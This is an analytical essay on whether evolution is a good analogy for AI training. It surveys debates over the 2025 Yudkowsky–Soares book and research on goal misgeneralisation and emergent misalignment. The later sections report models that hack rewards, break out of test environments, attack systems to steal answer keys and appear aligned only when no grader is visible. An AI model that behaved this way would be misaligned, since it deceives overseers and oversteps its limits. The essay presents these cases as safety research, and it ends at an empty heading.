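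Philosophers and biologists have debated a more technical version of the question. The biologist Alan Grafen showed that the equations for changes in gene frequency correspond to the mathematics of an agent choosing the best available option. If every organism is doing as well as it can by inclusive fitness, selection doesn't change gene frequencies and no available variant would spread. This supports Hamilton's remark that organisms *appear* to be maximising inclusive fitness. If Grafen is right, it is reasonable to treat inclusive fitness as the counterpart of a training objective. However, his result doesn't guarantee that a population will ever reach the optimum, and it has no bearing on what organisms want.

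Benjamin Allen, Martin Nowak and E. O. Wilson argued in 2013 that inclusive fitness exists only for a small subset of evolutionary processes, because calculating it requires dividing offspring among the individuals whose actions produced them. Suppose a nest produces four extra chicks if two birds guard it and none if only one does. If either guard left, all four extra chicks would be lost, so each guard seems to be responsible for four, but there are only four in total. Defenders of inclusive fitness use statistical averages to divide such effects, and Allen, Nowak and Wilson replied that one can't infer causes from those averages.

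Their criticism weakens one use of the evolution analogy. Yudkowsky and others find it striking that people failed to adopt even a very simple and exact target, but inclusive fitness is neither simple nor exact if it is undefined for much of social life. Claim 1 survives the criticism, because one can restate it in terms of gene variants that became more common, and people don't aim to spread those either.

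In a 2018 book on agents and goals in evolution, the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguished between treating an evolved organism as an agent and treating natural selection itself as one, both of which biologists sometimes do. He thought that treating an organism as an agent could be useful when its traits all contribute to a single overall goal, but he was much more doubtful about treating natural selection that way, as people do when they write that evolution "wanted" humans to have more children. TekhneMakre came to a similar conclusion while debating Cannell, and stopped saying that humans are misaligned with evolution, because evolution has no utility function. In the debate he proposed the word "selection-misaligned" for a mind that pursues one thing after a process selected it for another.

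Even the choice to examine humans is optional. In *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting*, tailcalled observes that far more of life consists of bacteria or trees than of people, so how one describes what evolution produces depends on how one weights living things. If each cell counted equally, humans would barely count in the total. But the evolution analogy is about how minds get their goals, which is a good reason to look at people instead of trees.

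### The wish for status

The human desire for social status seems to have survived the move to modern life unusually well. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* argues that people in every culture learn what earns prestige, whether money or military success, and that many spend decades pursuing it through careers their ancestors could not have imagined. Selection would favour such a desire. According to *Psychological Foundations of Human Status Allocation* (2020), rank in a group determines access to food, territory, mates and allies.

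The essay contrasts status with male sexual preferences, which respond to visible features. A man who learns that a woman is infertile doesn't usually find her less attractive. Status has no fixed appearance, and people seek it even on internet forums where nobody sees anyone's face. If selection could connect human planning to something so abstract, giving a mind an abstract goal looks more feasible. But then the lack of a concept of inclusive fitness may not fully explain why evolution failed to make people pursue it.

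Byrnes doubted that the brain needs a concept of status. A teenager may want to sit with the popular children at lunch and dream of film stardom at dinner without connecting the two. Byrnes proposed that people have an inborn reward for feeling liked or admired, and that they find ways to get it through ordinary learning. He argued that this mechanism works for some social goals but wouldn't work for inclusive fitness, because nobody can observe an action's effect on it until long afterward.

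The argument also risks defining the goal to fit the behavior, as the essay acknowledges in a footnote. If "status" means whatever people turn out to compete for, they can't fail to pursue it. For example, people put great effort into their rank in video games, which could count as the desire for status either working well or misfiring. Settling this would require defining status in advance, which none of the participants did.

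Even if the wish for status is robust, it isn't a success by the standard of fitness. One reader thought that status may have been a proxy for fitness among our ancestors, but guessed that it is now only weakly linked to reproductive success, much less than its importance to people would suggest. Similarly, if a developer wanted an honest AI but got one devoted to seeming honest, the developer would not be pleased that this devotion lasted. The essayist agreed with the reader that lasting devotion to a proxy isn't success, and later wrote that evolution did not succeed at aligning humans and that the example doesn't show alignment to be easy.

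### One history, several verdicts

The participants mostly agreed about the facts and disagreed about which measure to use.

| Measure | How people have done | An AI with a similar record |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the population | Extremely well so far | Benefits people greatly while pursuing its own aims |
| Descendants compared with what was possible | Badly in rich countries | Does far less for people than it easily could |
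| What people try to achieve | Few aim at fitness, though many want children | Wants something related to what its developers intended |
| Survival of the traits selection favoured | Mostly well | Keeps its trained habits, with different results in new conditions |
| Lasting existence | Too early to tell | Survives and spreads, whatever happens to people |

Evolution has no intentions that could settle which measure is right for it, but developers can say which of these records would satisfy them, and it is hard to imagine them choosing the last. If their only concern is that AI might kill everyone, Cannell's measure is a reasonable choice, because extinction scores zero on it and human genes have avoided extinction. But people have so far had no way to live without genes, which build their bodies and brains. That dependence protected the genes even when people made no effort to pass them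 on, and an AI that could maintain its own hardware would not depend on people in the same way.

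## The 2025 book and the dispute over what the analogy shows

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares took the evolution analogy to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that a superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, and that governments should stop companies from racing to build one. Its fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", explains why such an AI would want the wrong things. The chapter includes scenes about an invented company, Galvanic, which trains an AI called Mink, and a dialogue between two aliens observing Earth. It also relies heavily on examples of what evolution has produced.

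### Ice cream, sucralose and the peacock's tail

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would have been very hard to predict ice cream from what selection favoured. Our ancestors ate fruit, honey and fat, but probably nothing sweet, fatty and frozen. This is mainly an example of claim 2, that the wants of a selected mind are hard to predict. It also fits claim 4, because people had to learn how to make ice cream before they could want it. It is a weaker example of claim 1, since ice cream contains plenty of the energy that the taste for sugar and fat used to secure. The prediction looks easier for someone who has studied human taste receptors.

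Sucralose, which has practically no calories, is a real counterpart of the sweetener in the invented example, so it supports claim 1 better. It also supports claim 4, including the part about growing ability, because people made it. The book warns that an AI might behave obediently while it is weak and later invent "its own sucralose version of subservience". The AI might, for example, find something that better satisfies its drive to serve people than real people do.

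The peacock's tail is different because the preference behind it still spreads genes. Peahens tend to mate with males that have showy tails, and their sons inherit the tails and attract mates in turn. The tail therefore doesn't show a gap between results and what selection favoured. But someone who knew only that selection favours reproduction would hardly have guessed that it would produce such a cumbersome ornament, so the tail still supports claim 2.

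None of the three examples supports claim 3, that a mind's wants will be many and irregular. Yudkowsky and Soares also chose them because they are surprising. People drink when they are thirsty and pull their hands out of fires, which is roughly what selection would favour, and an estimate of how often selection produces wants that don't serve fitness would have to count those wants too. The examples show that odd results happen, but they can't establish the book's much stronger statement that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict" and almost certainly different from ours, however developers train it.

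### Squirrels and shallow drives

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, in the book's online supplement, uses squirrels to explain how the odd results come about. It says that squirrels hoard nuts because they want to, and may not even know that this will give them food later. It gives the same reason as Yudkowsky's 2007 essays, that squirrels had to survive winters before any brain could plan for the sake of its genes, so selection found the simpler instinct first.

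The instinct is also crude. A few studies suggest that squirrels lose more than 70 percent of the nuts they hide, apparently because they forget where they put them. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water but ignore visible leaks that engineers have silenced. Leaks in a river nearly always make noise, so selection would not have favored a better way of detecting them.

The supplement explains human tastes the same way the essays did and calls our desires "proxies of proxies". It adds that thousands of separate pressures left people with a mess of contradictory urges, which supports claim 3 for humans.

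For AI, the supplement assumes that gradient descent also takes whatever mechanism most easily improves behaviour straight away. In its example, developers may have wanted an AI that improves people's lives and praises them only when this helps, but the AI seems to have acquired something like a basic impulse to flatter. The supplement also points out that the training data often doesn't distinguish being helpful from getting people to say the AI was helpful.

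These are two different faults. If users reward flattery and the AI learns to flatter, it has learned what training rewarded, and the developers rewarded the wrong thing, as the hen breeders did. An AI would resemble the squirrel only if it kept flattering people in situations where flattery had never been rewarded. The premise about what is easy to build is also less secure for a language model, which learns much about people from text before anyone rewards it for being helpful. The supplement partly allows for this. Its guess is that a future superintelligence will pass through a squirrel-like stage, but it describes this as only one way for things to get complicated.

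### MacAskill's charge and two replies

The philosopher William MacAskill, reviewing the book, thought evolution was a fine analogy for giving a layperson the gist of how AI training works. He also accepted that it illustrates the important fact that an AI in new conditions doesn't automatically want what its developers trained for. But he thought it was a bad guide to how difficult alignment is.

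His basic reason was that nobody was guiding evolution to produce creatures that would still maximise their fitness in unfamiliar surroundings, whereas developers will be trying to make AIs that still behave as intended in new situations. Developers can watch an AI in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to make it misbehave. They can shape a single mind throughout its training and look inside it to a limited extent. They can also train away any general desire for power, whereas natural selection strongly favoured organisms that wanted to survive and multiply.

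Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, replied that MacAskill had summarised only the beginning of the chapter's argument. On Gillen's reading, the full argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The link between an AI's training and its preferences is complicated, and people don't understand it well.
2. Some of the complications are hard to notice, and some are hard to fix.
3. Some appear only after the AI has thought and learned for a long time, reflected on itself and corrected itself, or built new AIs.
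4. So developers with anything like today's understanding can't realistically remove them all.

Only the first step uses the evolution analogy, with some examples from AI as support. Gillen thought MacAskill had presented the analogy as if it were meant to establish the conclusion by itself. He quoted the book's concession that if all the complications were visible early and easy to fix, its title would have to refer to any *fool* building it, rather than anyone.

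Another researcher answered that the book isn't nearly as careful to separate a single training run from the larger process in which developers look at the results and make changes. He doubted that many readers would have found Gillen's argument in it. Gillen agreed that the book doesn't discuss what happens in that larger process, but thought readers could work it out if errors are hard to see and fixes often fail in new situations.

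Gillen's reconstruction improves the argument but reduces how much evolution supports it. MacAskill's list of developers' tools responds to the second step, and human history provides almost no evidence about that step because, as Carlsmith had noted, nobody was watching for the gap. Human history provides a little evidence for the third step, since people changed their behaviour a great deal as they learned and reflected. The book's case for difficulty therefore has to rest mostly on evidence from AI systems or on general reasoning.

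A longer published reply to MacAskill, which MIRI staff helped write, describes the analogy's role in much the same way. It says evolution illustrates one specific point, that the link between a training target and what a mind wants after becoming much smarter is by default complex and dependent on accidents. It denies that the book infers that people will fail to align AI simply because evolution failed to align people. The reply then makes the case without evolution. It argues that training for success tends to create many internal forces that balance one another in the training conditions, and that developers' fixes tend to hide the symptoms, as with rules that hold until the user switches to Portuguese.

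The reply also says that the book puts little weight on Yudkowsky's older thesis that human value is fragile. That thesis concerned a near miss, such as an AI that cares about love and happiness but not about music or freedom. According to the reply, today's methods are too crude to come that close, and the more likely failure is an AI that has learned roughly the right goals for its training conditions but would choose something very different if it could have whatever it liked. This continues the shift, already visible in "AGI Ruin", from a programmed utility function to learned goals.

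Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, defended the chapter against a blogger who complained that it offered metaphors instead of arguments. Harms thought it gave simple arguments and then spent many words building intuition, because new readers need that most. But he granted that the main text does not fully explore whether the differences between evolution and training affect the analogy. That omission is reasonable in a short popular book, but it makes the chapter least convincing to readers who already know the objections.

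### Changing descendants

Robin Hanson read the book on the day it came out and objected that its argument proved too much. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), he paraphrased the book as arguing that we can infer little about what a mind will want in new circumstances from the process that shaped it, so we can't predict what powerful AIs will want, and most of the things they could want would lead them to kill us. Hanson pointed out that this reasoning isn't specific to AI. Our descendants will also change through selection and learning, and later generations could be much more powerful than any people who stay as we are today. By the same reasoning, we should expect those generations to kill the people who haven't changed and to lead joyless lives, and we should prevent them from existing.

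Some people told Hanson that AI would change faster than human descendants. He answered that culture also changes values quickly, and that he wasn't sure why clock time should matter rather than the amount of time the creatures themselves experience. Others said that human desires are harder to reshape, but he thought culture made people quite pliable too.

One commenter compared values with the design of an engine. Most ways of putting iron together don't produce a working engine, and random changes to the blueprint would wreck it, but an engineer who wants the engine to run can choose changes that keep it running. Likewise, good things can last if beings who enjoy them deliberately create others who will.

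This answers Hanson only in part. Parents do try to pass on what they value, but nobody designs the way a culture drifts over ten generations, and AI developers are also trying to preserve something. A better answer is that human descendants start with human brains, including most of the same inborn rewards, so their values start out closer to ours. The objection then counts against a very general form of claim 2, that we can infer almost nothing about a mind's wants from its history. It is weaker against the narrower claim that a mind built in a new way may end up unlike us. Hanson rejected the general form directly, and also suggested that people might have a long time to reward or discourage what AIs do.

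### The complaint about testing

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book offers nothing anyone could test. They complain that the chapter has more than 1,400 words on Galvanic and about 800 on the aliens, but almost no research showing that current training produces alien motives. They think a theory of deep learning should make some prediction about existing systems, though they don't demand a hostile superintelligence as proof.

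Barnett and colleagues had a stake in the outcome, and they acknowledged it by opening with the remark that critics say their work will destroy the world. Their complaint is still serious. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI's friendly behaviour is weak evidence about its motives, because developers trained it until it behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say this about anyone. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, they say, but this is implausible without specific evidence.

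The cookie example works because people have long experience of colleagues and know that very few are poisoners. Nobody has comparable experience of AI systems that could overpower people, so we can't reuse the same low starting estimate. But the book's supplement lists cases of AI systems behaving badly and says they look just like what its theory predicts. If bad behaviour counts in favour of the theory, good behaviour has to count at least a little against it, though Claim 4 explains why the amount may be small.

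Barnett and colleagues also prefer to compare training with how a single brain learns, and they give an example in which people get what they train for. If a culture universally regards lending at interest as immoral, you can reliably predict that a child who grows up there will think so too. This is a fair counterexample to a strong form of claim 2. But predicting a belief doesn't let you predict everything people will do about it. Medieval merchants who lived under such a rule devised contracts that earned them interest under another name.

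Collier makes a related criticism of the argument's history in *More Was Possible* (2025). The book treats the fact that AIs are "grown, not crafted" as evidence that they will have strange values. But Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion by 2006, when, according to Collier, he assumed that people would craft AIs by hand. She thinks his reason then was that an AI's values would shift as it rapidly improved itself. If that argument is right, how people built the earlier versions hardly matters, and if it's wrong, the new evidence should have been able to change his conclusion.

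Collier's history is slightly oversimplified, since his draft from that year already used the tank classifier story to warn about trained networks. Two different arguments can also support the same conclusion. But she is right that being grown could count for or against the book's case, because today's systems are trained largely on human writing. She notes that the jealous persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, one of the book's examples of strangeness, behaved in a very recognisably human way.

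### Breeding people for friendliness

Paul Christiano proposed a different comparison three years before the book. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a response to "AGI Ruin", he called natural selection a relatively weak analogy for machine learning, mainly because people can deliberately shape an AI's training. He thought animal breeding was closer. He thought people bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely stay that way up through the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly people carefully ran the breeding at each stage, he thought the programme might break down only at a level very far beyond present human abilities.

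In the same list, Christiano agreed that AI systems have a good chance of permanently taking power from humanity, and that an AI with almost any motive might behave well in training to keep its influence. But he denied that training has to take an AI from low intelligence to high in one drastic jump, since developers can keep training it as its intelligence gradually increases. In another exchange, he added that the overseer can be nearly as capable as the system in training.

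After the book appeared, Zack Davis, who wrote the dialogue between Simplicia and Doomimir, complained that it doesn't answer this argument. He thought that if Christiano was right, this seriously undermined the book, which has a whole chapter arguing otherwise. He found no reply in the chapter's online resources either.

*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* gives an earlier reply that does not appear in the book. It objects that people in a breeding programme might learn to game whatever measure the breeders used. It also notes that although developers can shape training in principle, they lack a theory of how to do it well.

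A small invented calculation shows what gaming would do. Suppose a person's score on a friendliness test is their real friendliness plus their skill at seeming friendly, and that the two are unrelated, follow a bell curve and vary equally. Breeders choose parents who score 2 points above average. On average, 1 of those points comes from real friendliness and 1 from seeming friendly. If the skill at seeming friendly has three times the variance of real friendliness, the parents' advantage in real friendliness is

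2 × 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.5

and the other 1.5 points come from appearances. Breeding still makes people friendlier in both cases, assuming that both traits are heritable, but it also makes them better at pretending, and the score alone doesn't reveal the proportions. The result depends on how good the test is, which is why Christiano's condition that careful people run the programme is so important.

A member of MIRI's staff gave Davis another answer, while stressing that neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had seen it. Tigers can ambush prey despite being bright orange, because their prey can't easily tell orange from green. Selection made tigers hard for deer to see, regardless of how they look to humans. In the same way, the staff member argued, developers can shape an AI only along the dimensions they know how to measure, and it may turn out strangely along the others. Dog breeders have the advantage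 of starting with a familiar animal that can only change so far, yet they still produced bulldogs and pugs that struggle to breathe.

One reader pointed out that selection did succeed in making the tiger hard for its prey to see. If AI is similar, developers would get what they measured, along with some oddities elsewhere. Davis added that an oddity might be quite harmless, such as chatbots' fondness for the word "delve", so pessimists have to explain why the unmeasured traits would be deadly. He also disputed the book's suggestion that training the same AI twice might produce different preferences. Researchers have found that separately trained networks often learn very similar internal representations, so he thought the difficulty was choosing the right training data rather than the chaos of the process. Although he objected to the book's argument, Davis considers superintelligence terrifying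 and gave money to MIRI.

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, an essay written in response to the book, compares AI training to dog breeding. People chose the conditions in which dogs lived and bred, much as developers choose an AI's training data and rewards. Compared with wolves, dogs have lower resting levels of stress hormones and respond strongly to human faces, and many breeds rarely attack people unprompted. The essay argues that it makes little sense to judge dogs by whether they maximise their inclusive fitness in every possible environment, because nobody bred them for that.

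The essay predicts that gradient descent will do better than breeding because it adjusts the network directly and because a language model can already represent an idea such as human welfare. Pope had given the same reasons. Still, the comparison with breeding captures the fact that developers can choose what to reward. The comparison with a human lifetime misses this, because a brain's inborn rewards are largely fixed and sometimes make cruelty or cheating feel good.

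But the essay doesn't assume that a superintelligent dog would be safe. Such a dog might replace people with ideal owners who play with it more, much as people replace sugar with sucralose. Breeders could try to prevent this by breeding for better goals as the dogs grew cleverer and checking the results at every stage.

The last check would be the hardest for breeders. One defender of the evolution analogy argued that it captures a particular kind of distribution shift, from a world with few options to one where a mind can rearrange its surroundings as it likes. Nobody can properly test how a person would behave as emperor of the galaxy, because no sensible subject would believe the test. The reply to MacAskill gives the example of a general who might stage a coup. His army grows gradually if he gets one new soldier a day, but his conduct while a coup would fail doesn't reveal what he'll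 do when it would succeed. This is the best objection to the breeding comparison, because a dog never reaches a point where its breeders can't stop it. The objection is weaker if developers can learn to recognise the relevant motives before an AI reaches that point, and Christiano thought they could study such motives in advance.

### Foxes bred for tameness

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began the best-known experiment in breeding for friendliness, selecting silver foxes in Siberia only for how they behaved towards people. Lyudmila Trut, who worked with him and later led the project, described the method in a 1999 article. Starting when each pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it. At seven or eight months the foxes received a score for tameness. Typically, no more than about one male in twenty and one female in five became parents.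 The experimenters did not train the foxes and limited their contact with people, so that any change in tameness would come from their genes.

The foxes changed quickly. Trut reported that 18 percent of the pups in the tenth generation belonged to the tamest class, which whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters like dogs. That share rose to 35 percent in the twentieth generation and had reached 70 to 80 percent by the time she wrote. Some foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails or white patches, although nobody had selected for these traits.

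In 2019, Kathryn Lord and colleagues criticised the usual version of this story. The founding foxes descended from stock that fur farmers in eastern Canada had been breeding since the nineteenth century, so they were not wild animals, and some farm foxes there were already tame or had white patches long before Belyaev began. Lord and colleagues therefore doubted that selecting for tameness had created the whole set of doglike traits. Their criticism does much less to weaken the finding that selection made the foxes tamer, though it means that Belyaev's foxes were already partway to tameness when he began.

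The experiment is some evidence against a strong form of claim 1. The breeders selected foxes for their response to people and got foxes that seem to enjoy human company for its own sake. This suggests that selecting for behaviour can produce a matching desire when the test comes close to measuring that desire and the animal's brain already has a related tendency. Fox pups whimper for their mothers, so selection may only have had to strengthen an existing attachment and redirect it towards people.

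The fox experiment can't show how far the want extends. The test didn't distinguish liking to be stroked from caring whether the person doing the stroking is well, so a fox could have the first without the second. The foxes also didn't know that their behaviour decided whether they would breed, so they had no reason to pretend. They had no more power over their keepers than their ancestors had, so the experiment didn't test the part of claim 4 about growing ability.

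### Where the sides differ

Almost everyone in this dispute accepts the modest form of claim 1, that a process selecting for one thing *can* yield a mind that wants other things. MacAskill grants it explicitly, and Christiano's preference for breeding as the analogy doesn't require him to deny it. Barnett and colleagues come closest to rejecting it for AI, because they think training a network directly ties its behaviour closely and fairly predictably to the data. Hanson and Davis mainly dispute claim 2, although Davis shares much of the book's alarm and Hanson little.

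Among the defenders, both Gillen and the reply to MacAskill concede that evolution alone doesn't establish how hard alignment is. They expect failure because they think developers' fixes will be shallow and will stop working once an AI is capable enough to resist correction. MacAskill, who puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1 and 10 percent, expects developers to learn enough from each generation of AI, with help from AI systems themselves, to make the next one safer. Human evolution can't show which side is right, because natural selection has no equivalent of developers inspecting one generation and using what they learn to improve the next.

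## What trained AI systems show directly, 2021 to 2026

AI researchers can change what a system encounters in training and see whether it then pursues something different, which nobody can do with early humans. They began with small game-playing agents in 2021 and have since moved to language models. Some critics of the evolution analogy think such results should replace it.

The results are easy to misread, because a system can misbehave for several reasons. The training objective may have been flawed, as with the hens bred for eggs. Or the objective may have been right but the system's goal misgeneralised, as with the delivery robot that looked for red roofs. Or the system may have only a habit, which it repeats whatever the result. Putting an obstacle in its way can help tell a goal from a habit, since a system with a goal will look for another route. These faults can occur together. As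 *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes, developers can specify a goal imperfectly and the system can then generalise it badly.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges monsters and other hazards, and collects a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else scores. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 different levels, so it could not just memorise a route, and it became good at the game.

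Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The agent still ran and jumped skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. It collected some coins anyway, because a player heading right often bumps into them. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a follow-up, estimated how much of the score came from hitting coins by chance. Its agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, against 55.50 percent for a baseline agent, and the small difference could be because its agent was better at staying alive.

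The reward was exactly right, so CoinRun is an example of claim 1, that selecting for one thing can produce a system that pursues another. It also fits the half of claim 4 about changed surroundings, since no test with the coin in its usual place would have revealed the problem. It counts against one version of the objection that training and evolution work differently, because gradient descent adjusted the acting network directly, with no genome in between, and the network still learned a proxy. But the agent began with no concept of a coin, so the experiment doesn't rebut Pope's argument about missing concepts.

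When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. A similar agent in a maze was harder to correct. It had been trained with a piece of cheese always in the upper right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training helped, but the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

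In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Langosco and colleagues then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. Nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so whether this is a mistake depends on which one the developers intended.

An agent trained on a game with keys and chests behaved more like the squirrel that hoards nuts. It scored only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent was usually short of keys. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, though half of the keys were useless. It sometimes tried to pick up the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed how many keys it had. Langosco and colleagues themselves drew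 the comparison with evolution, and added that a proxy can be easier to learn than the real target because it gives feedback more often.

It's less clear that the CoinRun agent had a goal in any rich sense. The network had two parts, an "actor" that chose moves and a "critic" that predicted future reward. The critic predicted the most reward when the player was standing at the end wall. But when the researchers made that wall permeable, the actor moved the player straight through it all 114 times the player got there. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, so the agent may not have had a single goal. This slightly supports claim 3, that such a system's wants will be many and irregular.

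Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test. Take the path τ that a system follows in the new conditions, and compare how probable it would be for an agent pursuing some goal with how probable it would be for a "device" that only maps what it sees to what it does. The goal has misgeneralised if the reward is low and, on average,

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

They tried this method on paths they constructed in a small grid. The method gave a path towards the goal's old position a 99.99 percent probability of coming from an agent, and a path that wandered at random only 7 percent. But the calculation becomes impractical in larger environments, so it didn't settle whether "go right" was a goal or a habit. The experiments also don't show that the agent was a mesa-optimiser.

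### Agents whose skill changes their surroundings

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea to every kind of learning system. They define a system's goal as having misgeneralised if the system behaves in new conditions as if it had some other goal, even though it could do the intended task there with a little tuning. The definition does not require anyone to find that other goal represented inside the system.

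One of their agents moved around a grid, gaining a point for each apple and losing one whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, each of which destroyed a monster on contact. Training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In test games of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Its training experience contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart, since it had scored points for apples and never for shields, but the difference had affected its score too little for it to learn the distinction. Agents trained on 100-step games did not have the problem.

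Another agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. It learned continuously, with no separate test phase. At first it chopped so badly that any improvement in chopping raised its reward. Then it became good enough to cut down nearly all the trees, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In versions where trees could not regrow once all were gone, the forest never recovered.

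These two agents illustrate how growing ability can reveal the gap, which is the half of claim 4 that CoinRun leaves out. In CoinRun researchers moved the coin, but these agents brought about the unfamiliar conditions by their own success, much as people did by inventing sucralose. The tree-chopping agent also shows a limit to the hope that developers can keep correcting a system as it improves, because further training helped only while the forest could still regrow. Still, chopping as fast as possible had always worked until then, so the agent may simply have lacked experience.

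Shah and colleagues found another case by accident. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it often had a partner that knew the order, so it learned to follow. When the researchers gave it a partner that always chose the wrong order, it kept following and losing points, although it could observe every loss. It did far worse than it would have by moving at random. When they instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck and did little harm. The agent did more harm with the wrong partner because it could still pursue the wrong goal competently. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) extends this point to systems that plan. If a system's estimate of which outcomes are good is biased, improving its understanding of the world can make matters worse, because it will plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

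Two of the cases from Shah and colleagues involve language models, and both are harder to classify. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher ten examples of a dialogue in which it asks for the values of two unknowns and then works out a sum. Given a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" It seems to have picked up a habit of asking at least one question before answering. The other model, InstructGPT, was trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. It may have learned to be informative because almost all of its training questions were innocent. But its raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like this one, in which case the objective was at fault.

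Shah and colleagues also confirmed the CoinRun result and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. They acknowledged that they had designed many of their examples to go wrong, so the examples provide little evidence of how often training goes wrong by itself. The same is true of Langosco's examples. Supporting a forecast like Soares's, that alignment will *predictably* fail to generalise, would require evidence of that frequency.

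### Narrow training with wide effects

In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved language model to write computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then behaved badly outside coding too, suggesting theft and violence as ways to make money and choosing Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes this result and an odder follow-up, in which a model trained to use nineteenth-century bird names began to express nineteenth-century opinions about women.

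The researchers had chosen a bad objective on purpose, but nothing in it rewarded admiration for Hitler. The result surprised them, which gives some support to claim 2, that the wants of a trained mind are hard to predict, though it is more a change of character than a new goal. Some people in AI safety, Yudkowsky among them, thought it was good news. They had feared that training on examples would produce good behaviour only in small, separate areas, in a mind that was otherwise indifferent. But if a few bad examples can make a model broadly bad, it might also take only a few good ones to make it broadly good, because it already has a concept of goodness from human writing. What the examples imply also seems to matter. If the user explained that the flawed code was for a class on computer security, a model could write it without the wider change.

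Developers may accidentally train models to behave badly. *Reward hacking* means exploiting a flawed objective to get a high score in a way the developers did not intend, such as altering a test instead of fixing the program. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that a model that learns a shortcut on one task can develop a general strategy of pursuing whatever it can get an evaluator to reward. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in November 2025 that reward hacking in its production training could lead to wider misalignment.

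It followed this up in August 2026 with a larger experiment. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus, which they called Hacker-Opus, on 80 production environments in which they knew a model could cheat. They meant this to represent a plausible training run in which nobody had worked to prevent cheating.

Besides learning to cheat, Hacker-Opus broke out of its permitted area in simulated cybersecurity tests and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It was willing to tamper with its own reward, and it gave dangerous advice about weapons when this would satisfy a grader. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack. Hacker-Opus's written reasoning showed a strong drive to please the grader or score highly. Yet when there was no visible grader and no reward for misbehaving,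 it appeared aligned. Qi and colleagues found no sign of a drive to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the task in hand.

Hacker-Opus fits the evolution analogy poorly. Its training rewarded high scores and it came to pursue high scores, so it is more like an imaginary human who cares about fitness than a real one who uses contraception. Bostrom had expected roughly this kind of reward-seeker, but his would have wanted all future reward, whereas Hacker-Opus stopped at the end of the task. It is therefore strong evidence that flawed objectives can produce dangerous behaviour, but weak evidence for claim 1. It does support claim 4. Qi and colleagues say it is very hard to tell from ordinary evaluations that the model is misaligned, because the misbehaviour depends on a cue that those evaluations may lack.

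Encouragingly, Hacker-Opus still refused when a normal user asked for help with a terrorist plot. The good conduct it had learned earlier survived extensive practice at cheating, at least outside graded tasks. Alexander was struck by the contrast with the insecure-code experiment, where the bad character spread to everything. He tentatively suggested that a model may regard beating a grader as part of its job, and so have no need to see itself as a villain.

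In another explanation, which Astral Codex Ten summarises, the blogger Nostalgebraist divides misbehaviour into reflexes and goal-seeking. A chatbot's clickbait phrasing is a reflex, because it appears without any planning and persists after a hundred requests to stop. An attack on a grader is goal-seeking, because it takes many steps and the model carries them out only where they would bring a reward. He suspects that reflexes spread from graded tasks to ordinary use and that goal-seeking does not. He bases this on his everyday use of two models rather than an experiment, but the distinction matters in practice because a persistent annoying habit need not be an early sign of a dangerous goal.

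John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a different distinction, between automatic graders, which a model can hack, and graders that make loose judgements, which it can only flatter or manipulate. If models treat people as the second kind of grader, they will misbehave towards people more subtly, and a lack of dramatic attacks in ordinary use will be less reassuring.

One way to reduce the spread is *inoculation prompting*, in which developers ask for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts so that the model is less likely to show it when nobody asks. Work from 2025 found that this could prevent the wider misalignment and reduce reward hacking. Researchers at Anthropic noted that it can be difficult to choose an effective prompt in advance, and that longer training weakened the effect in some cases. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns, more seriously, that after common remedies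 the wider misalignment can still appear when the context contains particular cues. A developer who tested without those cues would conclude that the remedy had worked, which is the situation claim 4 describes.

### The incidents of 2026

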